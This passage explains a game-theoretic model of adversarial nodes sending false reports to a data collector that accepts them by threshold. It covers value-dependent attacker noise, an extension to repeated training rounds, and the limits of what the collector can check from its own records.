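The early versions also assumed that the attacker draws its error from the same distribution whatever the true value is. But an attacker might lie more about high prices than about low ones. *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) proves that varying the error this way gives the attacker no advantage. The true value cancels out of both the gap between the reports and the error of the estimate, so both depend only on the nodes' errors. An attacker that varies its strategy with the true value therefore gets the same results as one that always uses the average of those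 strategies. The best thresholds and both sides' equilibrium payoffs stay the same.

This result covers any number of nodes and reports of many numbers, such as gradients. Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali also describe a 2026 extension to repeated rounds of model training, in which the collector adjusts both the threshold and the size of each training step. The extension relies on incentives instead of the reference set used by trust scores in federated training.

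The attacker still must not see the honest report before sending its own. If it did, it could place its report exactly 2 away from the honest one, on the side that increases the error. At t = 2, the collector would accept every time, with a mean squared error of about 2.33. Because a 100% acceptance rate normally implies an error of 0.33, the collector would greatly underestimate its error.

The collector can check some of this from its own records. Frequent rejections show that the attacker isn't cooperating, and the gaps between reports show whether it keeps the predicted distance. But the collector can't verify that at least one node is honest. If the attacker controls both nodes, it can send the same false price from each, and the collector will accept that price at any threshold because the gap is zero.
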